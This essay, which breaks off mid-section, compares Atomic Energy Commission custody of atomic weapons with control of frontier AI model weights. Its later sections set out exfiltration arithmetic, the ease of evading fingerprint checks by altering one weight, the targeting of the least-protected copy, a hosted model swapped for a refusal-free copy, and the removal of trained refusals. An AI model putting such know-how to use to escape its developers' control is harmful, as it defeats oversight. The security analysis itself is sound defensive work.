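# Why Physical Custody of Atomic Weapons Is a Poor Model for Controlling Frontier AI

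## What custody of atomic weapons was, and what a frontier AI model is

From 1947 the United States kept its atomic weapons in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Custody meant physical possession of the weapons and responsibility for guarding them, moving them and giving people access to them. Soldiers trained with the bombs and would have dropped them in a war, but could not take them for that purpose until the president directed the Commission to hand them over. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time, raise a similar question about who should hold a powerful technology on the public's behalf. Whether a civilian body, or anyone at all, could hold a model as the Commission held the bombs, so that others could not use it without a civilian decision, depends on what the Commission's custody consisted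 of and what kind of thing a model is.

### The arrangement of 1946

The Army built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, and in autumn 1945 Congress began to argue over who should run the programme in peacetime. One proposal, the May-Johnson bill, would have let serving officers sit on a part-time governing board and fill the two top executive posts. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead created a commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

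According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified internal account, supporters of the Act thought that civilians would win more cooperation from scientists and make a better impression abroad. They also held to the constitutional principle that civilians directly responsible to the president should control so destructive a force. Byron Miller recalled blunter motives in a 1948 law review article that the history quotes. Many people had seen the issue as a simple choice between war and peace, and many scientists had expected military control to prolong the arbitrary decisions they had endured during the war.

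Congress gave the armed forces a say in the Commission's work. The Commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on everything the committee considered relevant to weapons, and if the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the president. The head of the Commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, active or retired. Congress also told the president to transfer to the Commission all atomic weapons and their parts, the factories, the technical information and the fissile material, meaning the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. President Harry Truman did this by executive order, and the stockpile changed hands in the last weeks of 1946.

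The stockpile was small. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002) gives the totals as 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. Truman did not know how few there were until a White House meeting on 3 April 1947. The written report left the number blank, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told him aloud that it was about 13. None of the weapons was assembled, and the country had no competent team ready to assemble one.

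Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives different counts, with 32 weapons for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The Energy Department's numbers deserve more trust because they come from the government's own records and agree with what Lilienthal told Truman, though the department cautioned in its fact sheet, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, that it might revise them. On either count, the Commission began with few enough weapons to list on one sheet of paper.

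The armed forces helped the Commission look after the weapons. In January 1947 the Secretaries of War and the Navy set up the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military organisation under General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Its members learned to assemble, inspect and maintain atomic bombs, and it linked the services to the Commission at the working level. By about 1950 soldiers were doing most of the physical work of custody. At Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, the Commission had eleven people and the armed forces had approximately 500, including two assembly teams of 77 men each and about 200 guards. The soldiers inspected, repaired and guarded the weapons under the supervision of the eleven civilians. According to the Department of Defense's historians, the Commission had neither the staff nor a plan to do the job without the soldiers.

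So civilians held the bombs only in a limited sense. They owned them, remained responsible for them and supervised the people who handled them, but the armed guards at the gate were soldiers.

### Ownership, possession and authority to use

In ordinary speech, "custody" covers three powers that the law of 1946 kept separate. Ownership is legal title to a thing. Possession is physically holding it, and custody adds the duty to guard it and decide who gets near it. Authority to use is the legal power to order its use for a given purpose.

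In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee gave the Commission a list of six custody responsibilities. The first two were "accountability of weapons and components both nuclear and non-nuclear" and "physical protection of weapons and components in storage". The others were routine inspection, repairs within the custodian's competence, and making weapons available to combat crews for training and to scientists for study. Nothing on the list concerned the decision to drop a bomb. The Department of Defense's *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), a nuclear weapon safety manual, defines custody in much the same way, as responsibility for controlling, transferring and moving weapons and for access to them. It treats accountability, the first item on the 1948 list, as an optional part of custody.

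Congress made all fissile material within American jurisdiction the Commission's property, whoever had produced it, and former owners received compensation. The Commission could let a laboratory or a hospital keep some in its possession, but under the Act "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material". The Commission had to take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for something other than the stated purpose, and it could never give one applicant enough to make a bomb.

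The quarrel that followed was over possession of the weapons themselves. Custody had been a physical matter from the beginning. On 13 July 1945, three days before the first atomic test, Groves's deputy, Brigadier General T. F. Farrell, signed a receipt for the plutonium, which transferred it from the scientists of Los Alamos to the Army. After the Commission took over, the services wanted the finished weapons back. Brigadier General Brereton, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal in November 1947 that the forces could be ready to use the bombs at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". General Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Groves, argued that the men who would use a weapon in battle had to have handled, assembled and repaired it beforehand, and that a single military command should control it. In his memorandum he argued more generally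 that when a single function answers to two authorities, somebody will fail to act, perhaps out of confusion.

The case for civilian custody was partly technical. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, and he doubted that soldiers would recognise when a design needed improving. Lilienthal conceded only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons stationed at bases overseas. When Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked for the stockpile in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused. In public he called custody a proper function of the civil authorities. In his letter to Forrestal he gave four reasons: public policy, the close relation between custody and weapon research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. Two of these were practical reasons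 that could cease to apply. By 1950 the Commission could no longer claim superior technical competence, because soldiers were carrying out inspection and maintenance themselves and nobody still doubted their ability to do so.

Custody was separate from the authority to order a bomb's use, which Congress left out of the Act. The website President and the Bomb notes on its page *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that people often cite the Act as the statutory basis for the president's power to launch nuclear weapons, but the relevant passage concerns physical access and only lets the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman treated the decision to use the weapon as his own, and in 1948 he spoke of the grave responsibility that its existence placed on the president.

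The president is a civilian, so the decision to use a bomb would have been a civilian one whichever agency kept it. The Commission's possession added a step between an order to attack and the attack itself, because an agency outside the military chain of command had to hand over the bomb. After Truman's refusal, the Commission and the military worked hard to make that step quick, writing, rehearsing and revising joint plans for an emergency transfer.

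The step gave the Commission no veto. Gordon Dean, who followed Lilienthal as chairman, expected to give the president his views, alongside the Secretaries of State and Defense, before any weapons went to the military. When he heard that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for some, he telephoned the White House and learned that Truman had already decided to approve the request. Truman authorised it on 6 April 1951, according to a history the Commission prepared in 1961, which is attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, an internal note of the Kennedy White House. Dean saw the decision as the end of the Commission's "civilian responsibility" for part of the country's wartime reserve of bombs.

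Most of the stockpile passed to the armed forces over the next ten years. When Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, the arsenal had around 1,000 bombs, and the Commission still held all but a few dozen (Wellerstein 2012, *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*). His directive for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than 10 percent of a far larger stockpile. By then the armed forces no longer needed the Commission to hand over most of the weapons.

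The three powers could still be divided at a single site. As late as January 1969, state National Guard units manned more than half of the air defence batteries in the continental United States, some of them armed with nuclear Nike Hercules missiles. The guardsmen were under the operational control of the North American Air Defense Command, but they could not have custody of the warheads because they were not Department of Defense employees. At each site, a small federal detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads.

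### What a frontier model is

A frontier AI model consists of a set of hundreds of billions or more numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The structure of the program is widely understood, and almost all of the difference between a strong model and a weak one is in the values of the weights.

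Training sets those values. The developer starts with random weights and an enormous quantity of text, cut into fragments of words called tokens. At each point in the text, the computer uses the current weights to calculate how probable every possible next token is. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the weights yield fluent and often knowledgeable text. Further training on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results produces a system that follows instructions and declines some requests. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, and lasts weeks or months. People in the field use the word "compute" for both the processing and the chips that do it.

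When training ends, the developer has a file containing the model's weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary portable drive. Running the model to get outputs is called inference, and it also takes specialised chips, though far fewer than training does. Together the chips must have enough fast memory to hold the weights, so one copy of a large model is usually spread over several chips. A company with many customers runs many copies at once in different data centres, and each copy serves many people at the same time.

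People use a model in one of two ways. Most frontier developers sell access as a service. The customer types into a chat window, or connects software to the company's servers, and the company sends back the output while the weights stay on those servers. Because every request passes through its machines, the company can refuse certain requests, filter outputs, keep records and close accounts. It can also tighten these safeguards against misuse quickly.

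The other route is to publish the weights for anyone to download, as an open-weight model. Meta did this with its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done it too. Anyone who downloads the file and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further, and remove the refusals the developer trained into it. An open-weight licence may set conditions on use, but the developer cannot take back the copies as the Commission's inspector could take back the sample.

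Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most frontier models. They keep the weights on their own systems and in data centres rented out by cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models from its own data centres, so copies of the weights are on machines that Anthropic does not own. Governments mostly deal with these firms as customers. Congress ended private ownership of fissile material in the United States in 1946, but no US statute does the same for model weights.

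The three powers are divided differently for a frontier AI model. A company owns the weights. The company and its cloud providers possess them, and if the model is open-weight, so does everyone who has kept a copy. Authority over use is shared between the company, which sets terms, and millions of customers, who decide from minute to minute what to ask for. No one has the power the president had over atomic weapons, to permit their use on one occasion and no other.

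These are differences of law and business, and law can change. Congress could in principle give a civilian agency title to every frontier model, but whether the agency would then control anything depends on physical facts. Custody of a bomb consisted of separate tasks, such as counting the weapons, guarding them, moving them, giving people access to them and handing them over on order. Each task depended on some physical fact about bombs or the material inside them. The test for AI is whether the same fact is true of the weights, the chips or the service through which people use a model.

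## The physical facts that made possession amount to control

Possession of atomic weapons gave the Commission control because of five physical facts. Fissile material was scarce and came from a few huge plants. A capsule, the removable fissile core of an early bomb, could be in only one place at a time. Custodians could count what they held. Each weapon could be used only once. The capsule could be stored apart from the rest of the bomb, so that two parties had to act before anyone had a usable weapon. During the 1950s, the armed forces spread the weapons around the world and engineers began sealing the core inside them. The government then turned to coded locks to provide some of the control that possession had provided.

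### Scarce material from a few plants

Both materials in the first American bombs were hard to make. Uranium-235 is about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically almost exactly like the rest, so a plant has to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so engineers make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then dissolving the fuel and extracting the plutonium. The Manhattan Project separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited both sites.

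The other parts of a bomb were much easier to get. In August 1946 the Army's Sandia Base in New Mexico held mechanical and electrical assemblies for about 50 bombs of the Nagasaki type, but the country had only nine cores. The supply of fissile material therefore set the number of weapons. According to the Department of Defense history, planners before 1949 based their stockpile projections on the Commission's present and planned output, not on the targets they wanted to hit.

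Whoever controlled the plants could limit every later decision about bombs. Under a scheme that Truman approved in September 1952, the military said how many weapons it wanted, the Commission proposed production rates, and the president chose the programme. Secrecy about bomb design gave some further protection, but anyone who learned the design still needed several kilograms of a material that almost nobody could make.

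### One capsule, one holder

A directive to release ten capsules gave the armed forces ten and left the Commission with ten fewer. Every rule about transfers depended on this fact, which was so obvious that nobody in the custody dispute needed to say it. In June 1953 Eisenhower let capsules go to American-controlled bases and ships overseas on condition that no site received more capsules than it had bomb assemblies. Such a ceiling limits what a base can do only if the base cannot use one capsule to make another.

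The president could also make one person responsible for a particular group of weapons. When Truman released the first complete bombs in 1951, he designated General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative for their custody. The bombs went to Guam, and custody passed from the Commission to Vandenberg.

Though the Commission had no veto over transfers, holding the weapons let it delay one. On 16 January 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower approved a large new release. On 7 February the Commission's acting chairman told John F. Kennedy that it would wait "a reasonable period" before carrying out the order so that the new president could review it. The commissioners worried about sending more weapons to Western Europe and about the steady movement of bombs out of civilian custody. As late as May, as Belk noted to Kennedy's national security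 adviser, the Commission appeared to believe it should keep custody.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, protested. Kennedy approved the plan on 20 May, but he held back the additional weapons intended for allied forces and asked for a substantial reserve at the national storage sites. The Commission released a first batch, then waited again until the White House explained what "substantial reserve" meant. It lost the argument within weeks, but for about four months a civilian agency had been able to keep weapons from the military, against an existing presidential directive, simply because the weapons were in its storerooms.

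### Counting the stock

A stolen capsule would be missing from storage, so a custodian could look for theft by counting. From October 1953 the chief of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project had to keep a central record of the location and condition of every weapon and component in military custody. Eisenhower personally signed each authorisation to disperse weapons, and his staff kept the numbers on separate sheets so that someone who saw only the letter would not learn the totals. Still, the Defense Department's historians found small conflicts in the records between the totals for individual weapon types, especially before 1961, because different offices had used different accounting procedures.

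Finished capsules and bombs are separate objects, and a careful clerk can count them without error. Before plutonium becomes a capsule, though, it passes through a plant as liquid, powder and scrap, and there the operator can only measure it. Material accounting is the method for this. At the end of a period the operator empties the equipment as far as possible, measures what is there, and calculates:

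missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures only 560 kg, specialists call the 40 kg difference "material unaccounted for". Theft could explain it, but so could dust in the pipes or a small error in a set of large measurements.

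The size of the measurement error determines how large a theft must be for an inspector to detect it reliably. If the plant's 8,000 kg throughput carries an uncertainty of 1 percent, the calculation has a standard deviation of about 80 kg, and a shortfall of 40 kg is unremarkable. To keep false alarms to 5 percent when nothing is missing, the inspector must set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. But if someone had stolen exactly 132 kg, measurement error would push the result below the threshold half the time. To trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time, a theft must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg.

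The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of that much fresh plutonium within a month. In the example, an annual balance would reliably reveal a theft only if it amounted to about 33 bombs' worth of plutonium.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, confirms both the 8 kg and the factor of 3.29, which comes from the agency's requirement of 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. He also cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Miller estimated that a 1 percent uncertainty and an annual inventory would give a detection limit of 246 kg. That is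 slightly below the figure in the example because his estimate implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year.

To detect a loss of 8 kg in an annual balance of 8,000 kg, the operator would have to cut measurement uncertainty from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. Taking inventory every month would reduce the throughput in each balance to 667 kg and the detection limit to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three bombs' worth, and a thief could avoid detection by taking less than that each month.

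The 8 kg figure is open to dispute. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces lower estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The group estimated that a builder with little technical skill would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton explosion, somewhat more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and that a highly skilled builder would need 3 kg. If the 3 kg estimate is right, the same 263 kg would be enough for more than 80 bombs.

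Operators have run into these limits in practice. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the sealed boxes in which workers handled it. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place only to within about 15 percent, so even if all 69 kg was still in the boxes, inspectors could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that a bomb's worth was missing. They asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and it resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington pressure group, made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

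In the British case, the material really had left its proper place. At the Thorp plant in Sellafield, a pipe feeding a measuring tank leaked 83 cubic metres of liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff were the first to notice, when they found an anomaly in March 2005. Several of the safety instruments were out of order at the time. The plutonium was not stolen, but the accounts had missed a loss of more than 20 bombs' worth for months at a plant whose operator had described its accounting as close to real time.

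Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the plutonium industry, and his is not the only view. In 1990, the year of Miller's paper, an American Physical Society collection of symposium articles included J. E. Lovett's *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective*. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, which do not depend on the arithmetic. Still, more recent research has supported the critics. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) announced a study by the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, which concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect in time the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants.

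Even for solid, radioactive, expensive metal, accounting was never exact, but it could put a limit on the loss. An operator with an uncertainty of 80 kg cannot rule out a loss of plutonium, but can say with some confidence that it is less than two tonnes. This is possible only because material that leaves the plant is no longer there to be measured.

### A weapon that worked once

An atomic bomb can be used only once. The Army received the plutonium for the first atomic test "to be expended", and from then on one release of material could produce at most one explosion. A president who released nine weapons knew they could produce no more than nine explosions, and each explosion used up part of a known stock.

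For this reason a president could authorise a particular number of weapons for a particular purpose and leave the rest where they were. The military could also practise almost everything short of the explosion without touching that supply. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bomb assemblies without capsules so that crews could train by putting bombs together repeatedly at the pace their war plans required. Later rules let commanders use transferred weapons in exercises as long as they did not expend any.

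Because every strike uses up a weapon and a long war would need many, the generals wanted more bombs. In congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the Army's total requirement at 151,000 nuclear weapons, and he estimated that a single field army might fire 423 warheads in one day of intense combat, not counting anti-aircraft weapons. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1955 that commanders would use most of their allocation in the first few days of a war and should therefore have it at hand before the war began. The stockpile, by the Department of Defense count, rose from 438 in 1951 to 12,305 in 1959. With so many weapons at so many bases, the Commission could no longer keep them in its own storerooms without slowing the government's approved war plans.

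### Keeping the capsule apart from the bomb

At first, custodians stored capsules separately for engineering reasons. A plutonium core gives off heat that would eventually have melted the explosive around it. The batteries in the early bombs also ran down quickly, so crews kept the bombs in pieces and assembled them when needed.

The separation proved politically useful. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Joint Chiefs wanted bombs closer to the Soviet Union, and Truman let them send assemblies without capsules to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers. The capsules stayed in the United States with the Commission, ready to be flown out if the president approved. The armed forces now had nearly the whole bomb, by weight and by complexity. But an officer overseas could not have started a nuclear war on his own, because he would have needed the civilian Commission to send him a capsule.

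Eisenhower used the same method for the largest weapons. In August 1955 he allowed the military to hold most dispersed bombs outright but kept those above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the Commission's custody even on military bases. The Commission stationed a few civilian custodians at each base. Under the agreement that followed, a bomber crew could insert a capsule into one of these weapons only with a custodian's approval and in his presence. The agreement made exceptions for emergencies.

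The armed forces found this arrangement impractical. An aircraft that left a threatened base with an incomplete bomb had to land somewhere and collect a capsule before it could attack. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson added that the presence of a civilian on a warship, even with a good cover story, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In the spring of 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure that automatically transferred all the Commission's finished weapons to the military once a senior commander declared a defence emergency. That summer, military officers began to replace the Commission's custodians on ships, and from February 1957 they did so at every dispersed site, so both parties to the arrangement were now military. Eisenhower ended it in February 1959 and gave the military the remaining dispersed weapons.

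At the same time, weapon designers were removing the physical basis for control through possession. In the newer "sealed-pit" weapons, the fissile core was a permanent part of the device, so custodians had no capsule to withhold. They could still hold back the arming plug, as they did at the Nike Hercules sites, but a base with a sealed-pit weapon already had all the plutonium and explosive it needed.

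### From holding the weapon to holding a code

By the late 1950s, American atomic weapons were stationed with allied forces as well as American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later reported that the United States had based thousands of them abroad between 1945 and 1977, sometimes without the host countries' knowledge. Under North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) arrangements, American custodians kept the warheads while allied crews manned many of the aircraft and missiles. The Pentagon's working rule was that a custodian had control if taking the weapon from him would require an act of force.

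That standard was easy to meet when the warhead was in a guarded bunker. For an artillery rocket such as the Honest John, the American custodian kept the arming plug until he had a verified order. The Thor and Jupiter missiles had to launch quickly, so their warheads were already in place, and launching them took two keys, one held by the Americans and one by the ally. Some allied strike aircraft stood on fifteen-minute alert with complete American weapons aboard. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, accepted that a soldier guarding an armed aircraft on the runway had something close to custody of its bomb, but he thought custody ended when the aircraft took off.

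Holifield led an inspection of the European bases in late 1960, and his group recommended a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe. This is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The earliest were mechanical combination locks that blocked a circuit or physically blocked part of the weapon. Electromechanical versions followed, in which a soldier entered a four-digit code through a portable device. Later models used six-digit and then twelve-digit codes, accepted only a few wrong attempts, and could disable the weapon if someone kept guessing. In some recent designs the lock also encrypts the settings that the weapon needs to fire correctly, so someone without the code can't read them.

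With a working lock, the soldiers who have a weapon cannot use it without a code of a few digits, which can be sent by radio from thousands of kilometres away. No one has to guard each bomb or send a spare capsule by air. A single headquarters can therefore control thousands of weapons and still have them ready to use within minutes, which the Commission, with its storerooms and custodians, had found very difficult. Of all nuclear practices, these locks most resemble a company's control over access to an AI model.

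Locking a weapon with a code gives up one advantage of holding its capsule, because a capsule can be in only one place but any number of people can know a code. General Horace Wade recalled that, before the locks, the head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, could launch under certain conditions. A lock changes that only if the commander lacks the code. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the Air Force worried that codes would not arrive in time, so it set those of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, the locks gave the president no more control than before, because every launch crew knew the code.

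A lock also does not return a weapon to its owner. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not fire the weapons, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed to give them up in 1994. The locks might not have held against Ukrainian engineers with a laboratory and a few years. The weapons also still contained plutonium, which a state can eventually use to build a different bomb. American forces therefore kept the guards and the inventories after installing locks on their weapons.

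## Copying and stealing weights

A frontier model's weights have the same weakness as a lock code, because any number of people can have them at once. A custodian kept a plutonium capsule from everyone else simply by having it in his storeroom. Having weights on its servers doesn't let a company exclude others in that way, because a copy elsewhere would work just as well. The company can keep others out only by guarding every copy all the time. If someone takes a copy, the company's own files still work.

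### How long a copy takes

Companies that sell access to their strongest models rarely publish the number of weights, but the French developer Mistral does. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion weights, also called parameters, for Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from autumn 2026. Each step of the calculation uses only about 52 billion of them, but the selection changes from step to step, so anyone who runs the model needs the whole file.

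At one byte per weight, the file has 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes. Engineers measure network speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time to copy = 8.4 trillion bits ÷ bits per second

The copy takes 2 hours 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many households can buy. It takes 14 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 97 days at 1 megabit per second.

Opinions differ on whether large weight files are harder to steal. A 2024 study of weight security by RAND, an American policy research organisation, assumed that large files make theft "easier to monitor or prevent". *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article in the magazine AI Frontiers that quotes the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, calls copying terabytes trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. The arithmetic supports both views, because a file's size protects it only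 when the connection is slow.

A custodian can deliberately limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief would need more than three months of uninterrupted copying, which gives the guards that long to notice. A compressed copy at half a byte per weight would take about 49 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, aims to detect missing plutonium within a month. RAND recommends building limits of this kind into the hardware for the second-highest of its five security levels.

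A limit on a company's total outgoing traffic protects its weights less as the business grows, because the limit has to leave room for the text it sells. One developer's test results, on the model page *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, show a machine with four graphics processors producing about 1,700 tokens per second for a smaller Mistral model. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 54 kilobits per second, and Large 4's weights would take five years to leave at that speed. A company with a thousand such machines has to send out 54 megabits per second, and at that speed the weights could leave in about 43 hours.

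The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. Some thought this extremely useful and easy on legitimate users, and others thought it both ineffective and harmful to those users. The limit suits a small group of machines that return only text better than a large service that also sends out images and video. A company must also send complete models to new data centres, which it cannot do at a megabit per second, so it needs a fast channel with its own protections. Because a network limit does not stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building, RAND also recommends sweeping the premises for unauthorised devices.

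### Which file is the model

In the summer of 1946 the American atomic stockpile consisted of nine cores. An AI model is not a fixed set of objects like this, because the company constantly makes copies of it in the ordinary course of business.

Most copies of a model's weights are working copies, loaded into memory to run the model. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, all the examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight graphics processors. A provider that devoted 100,000 processors to it could therefore have 12,500 copies in memory at once, in addition to the stored files it loads them from. Other companies run copies too. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reported that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI also offered Mistral's previous models. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect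 weights: training, research, the company's own use, the service it offers the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

Engineers also save the complete weights at intervals during training, as checkpoints, so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work. The last few checkpoints may be almost as capable as the finished model. Developers then make variants from the finished weights. Mistral published three small models, each in a basic version, a version trained to follow instructions and a version for longer reasoning. It also offers its Large 3 model, which has about 675 billion weights, in several number formats. The model takes up about 1,350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, 675 at one byte and 340 at half a byte.

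These variants do not all behave alike. In the developer's tests of the smaller model, one compressed build was 40 percent smaller than Mistral's own release and scored 98.8 on school mathematics problems, against 99.2 for the original. Another build was almost the same size as the original but scored 78.4 on questions about diagrams, against 51.4. These are one person's measurements with one set of software, but they show why a government that ordered a company to hand over "the model" would have to say which files it meant. An order for only the finished weights would let the company keep a checkpoint from the day before, while an order for everything derived from the same training run would also cover files that customers had adapted for their own work.

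Testing a model's answers does not establish which file is running either. In November 2026 Prime Intellect, which runs open-weight models for customers, disclosed that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model with an altered copy for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the altered copy refused almost nothing but scored the same as the original on two tests of ability. A customer who checked only how well the model solved problems would have found nothing wrong.

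### Why no inventory is complete

Prime Intellect could have compared the files themselves. A standard method reduces a file of any length to a 64-character digital fingerprint. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The chance that two different files share a fingerprint by accident is about 1 in 10^77. An inspector with a list of approved fingerprints can therefore tell with near certainty whether a file in front of him is approved.

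An inspector cannot use a list of model fingerprints to find a copy that nobody shows him. The copy may be on a drive in another country, and a thief can change its fingerprint by altering one weight, without noticeably changing what the model can do. To show that no other copy exists, the inspector would have to search every storage device in the world, and someone could make a new copy the next day.

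Material accounting, the method that nuclear plants use, fails here because a thief can copy weights without removing anything. Suppose a laboratory begins the month with 40 stored copies, makes five and deletes three. It should have 42. If a thief copies one of them over the network, the laboratory will still count 42. The Japanese plutonium plants had a different problem, because powder stuck in their pipes made their accounts inexact. Those accounts still put a limit on the possible loss, whereas even an exact count of stored weights puts no upper limit on the number of copies outside the laboratory.

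Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a laboratory has to look for the act of copying. RAND recommends logging every time someone opens the weights and watching for unusual traffic. An auditor can count capsules again next year, but if a laboratory kept no log of a transfer, or an intruder altered the log, the auditor has no reliable record to check. RAND's fourth security level therefore includes hardware protection for the logs.

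Receipts also prove much less for model weights than for plutonium. When Brigadier General Farrell signed for the plutonium in July 1945, it passed from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army. If a company delivered weights to a government agency, a receipt would prove that the agency had a copy, but not that the company had kept none. Eisenhower's ceiling on capsules at overseas sites would also mean little for a model, since one file can supply every machine at a site. Running the model does not use up the file, so one release of weights allows any number of uses for as long as someone has the hardware.

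Any copy of the weights will do, so a thief can target the least protected one. RAND points out that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights through an additional, less secure copy. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 sites hold a model and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing a copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site loses a copy is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 percent, in a year and 63 percent over five years. A single loss is enough to end the owner's exclusive possession. Twenty bunkers with the same chance of losing one capsule would lose on average one capsule in five years, but the remaining capsules would be as hard to obtain as before.

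### Copies that nobody can call back

Two well-known leaks happened after developers gave copies to people they trusted. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on an internet forum. Meta could no longer decide who had the model, though it still had its own copies and owned the rights. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online without the company's permission, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND judges that a model among the best of its day has leaked beyond recovery at least once, and perhaps twice.

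Developers who publish a model's weights deliberately give up the ability to recall it. Mistral offered Large 4 as a service from 6 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 29 October. Until then, it could have ended everyone's access by closing the service. The licence lets others train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell it as a service needs a separate agreement. If Mistral finds out that a company has broken this condition, it can sue.

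According to news.at, Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could still make real attacks easier. Anyone with a copy can train those refusals away. RAND concluded that once a model is public, securing particular copies has no further value. The Commission's storerooms remained useful after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 because an American capsule still gave its holder something he could not get elsewhere, which a stolen copy of a public model does not.

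### What guards can do

Because copying weights leaves nothing missing, it is more important to prevent the first theft. RAND's 2024 study remains the common framework for doing so. Its researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways an attacker might reach the weights. These fall into nine categories, including stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical entry and bribed employees. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

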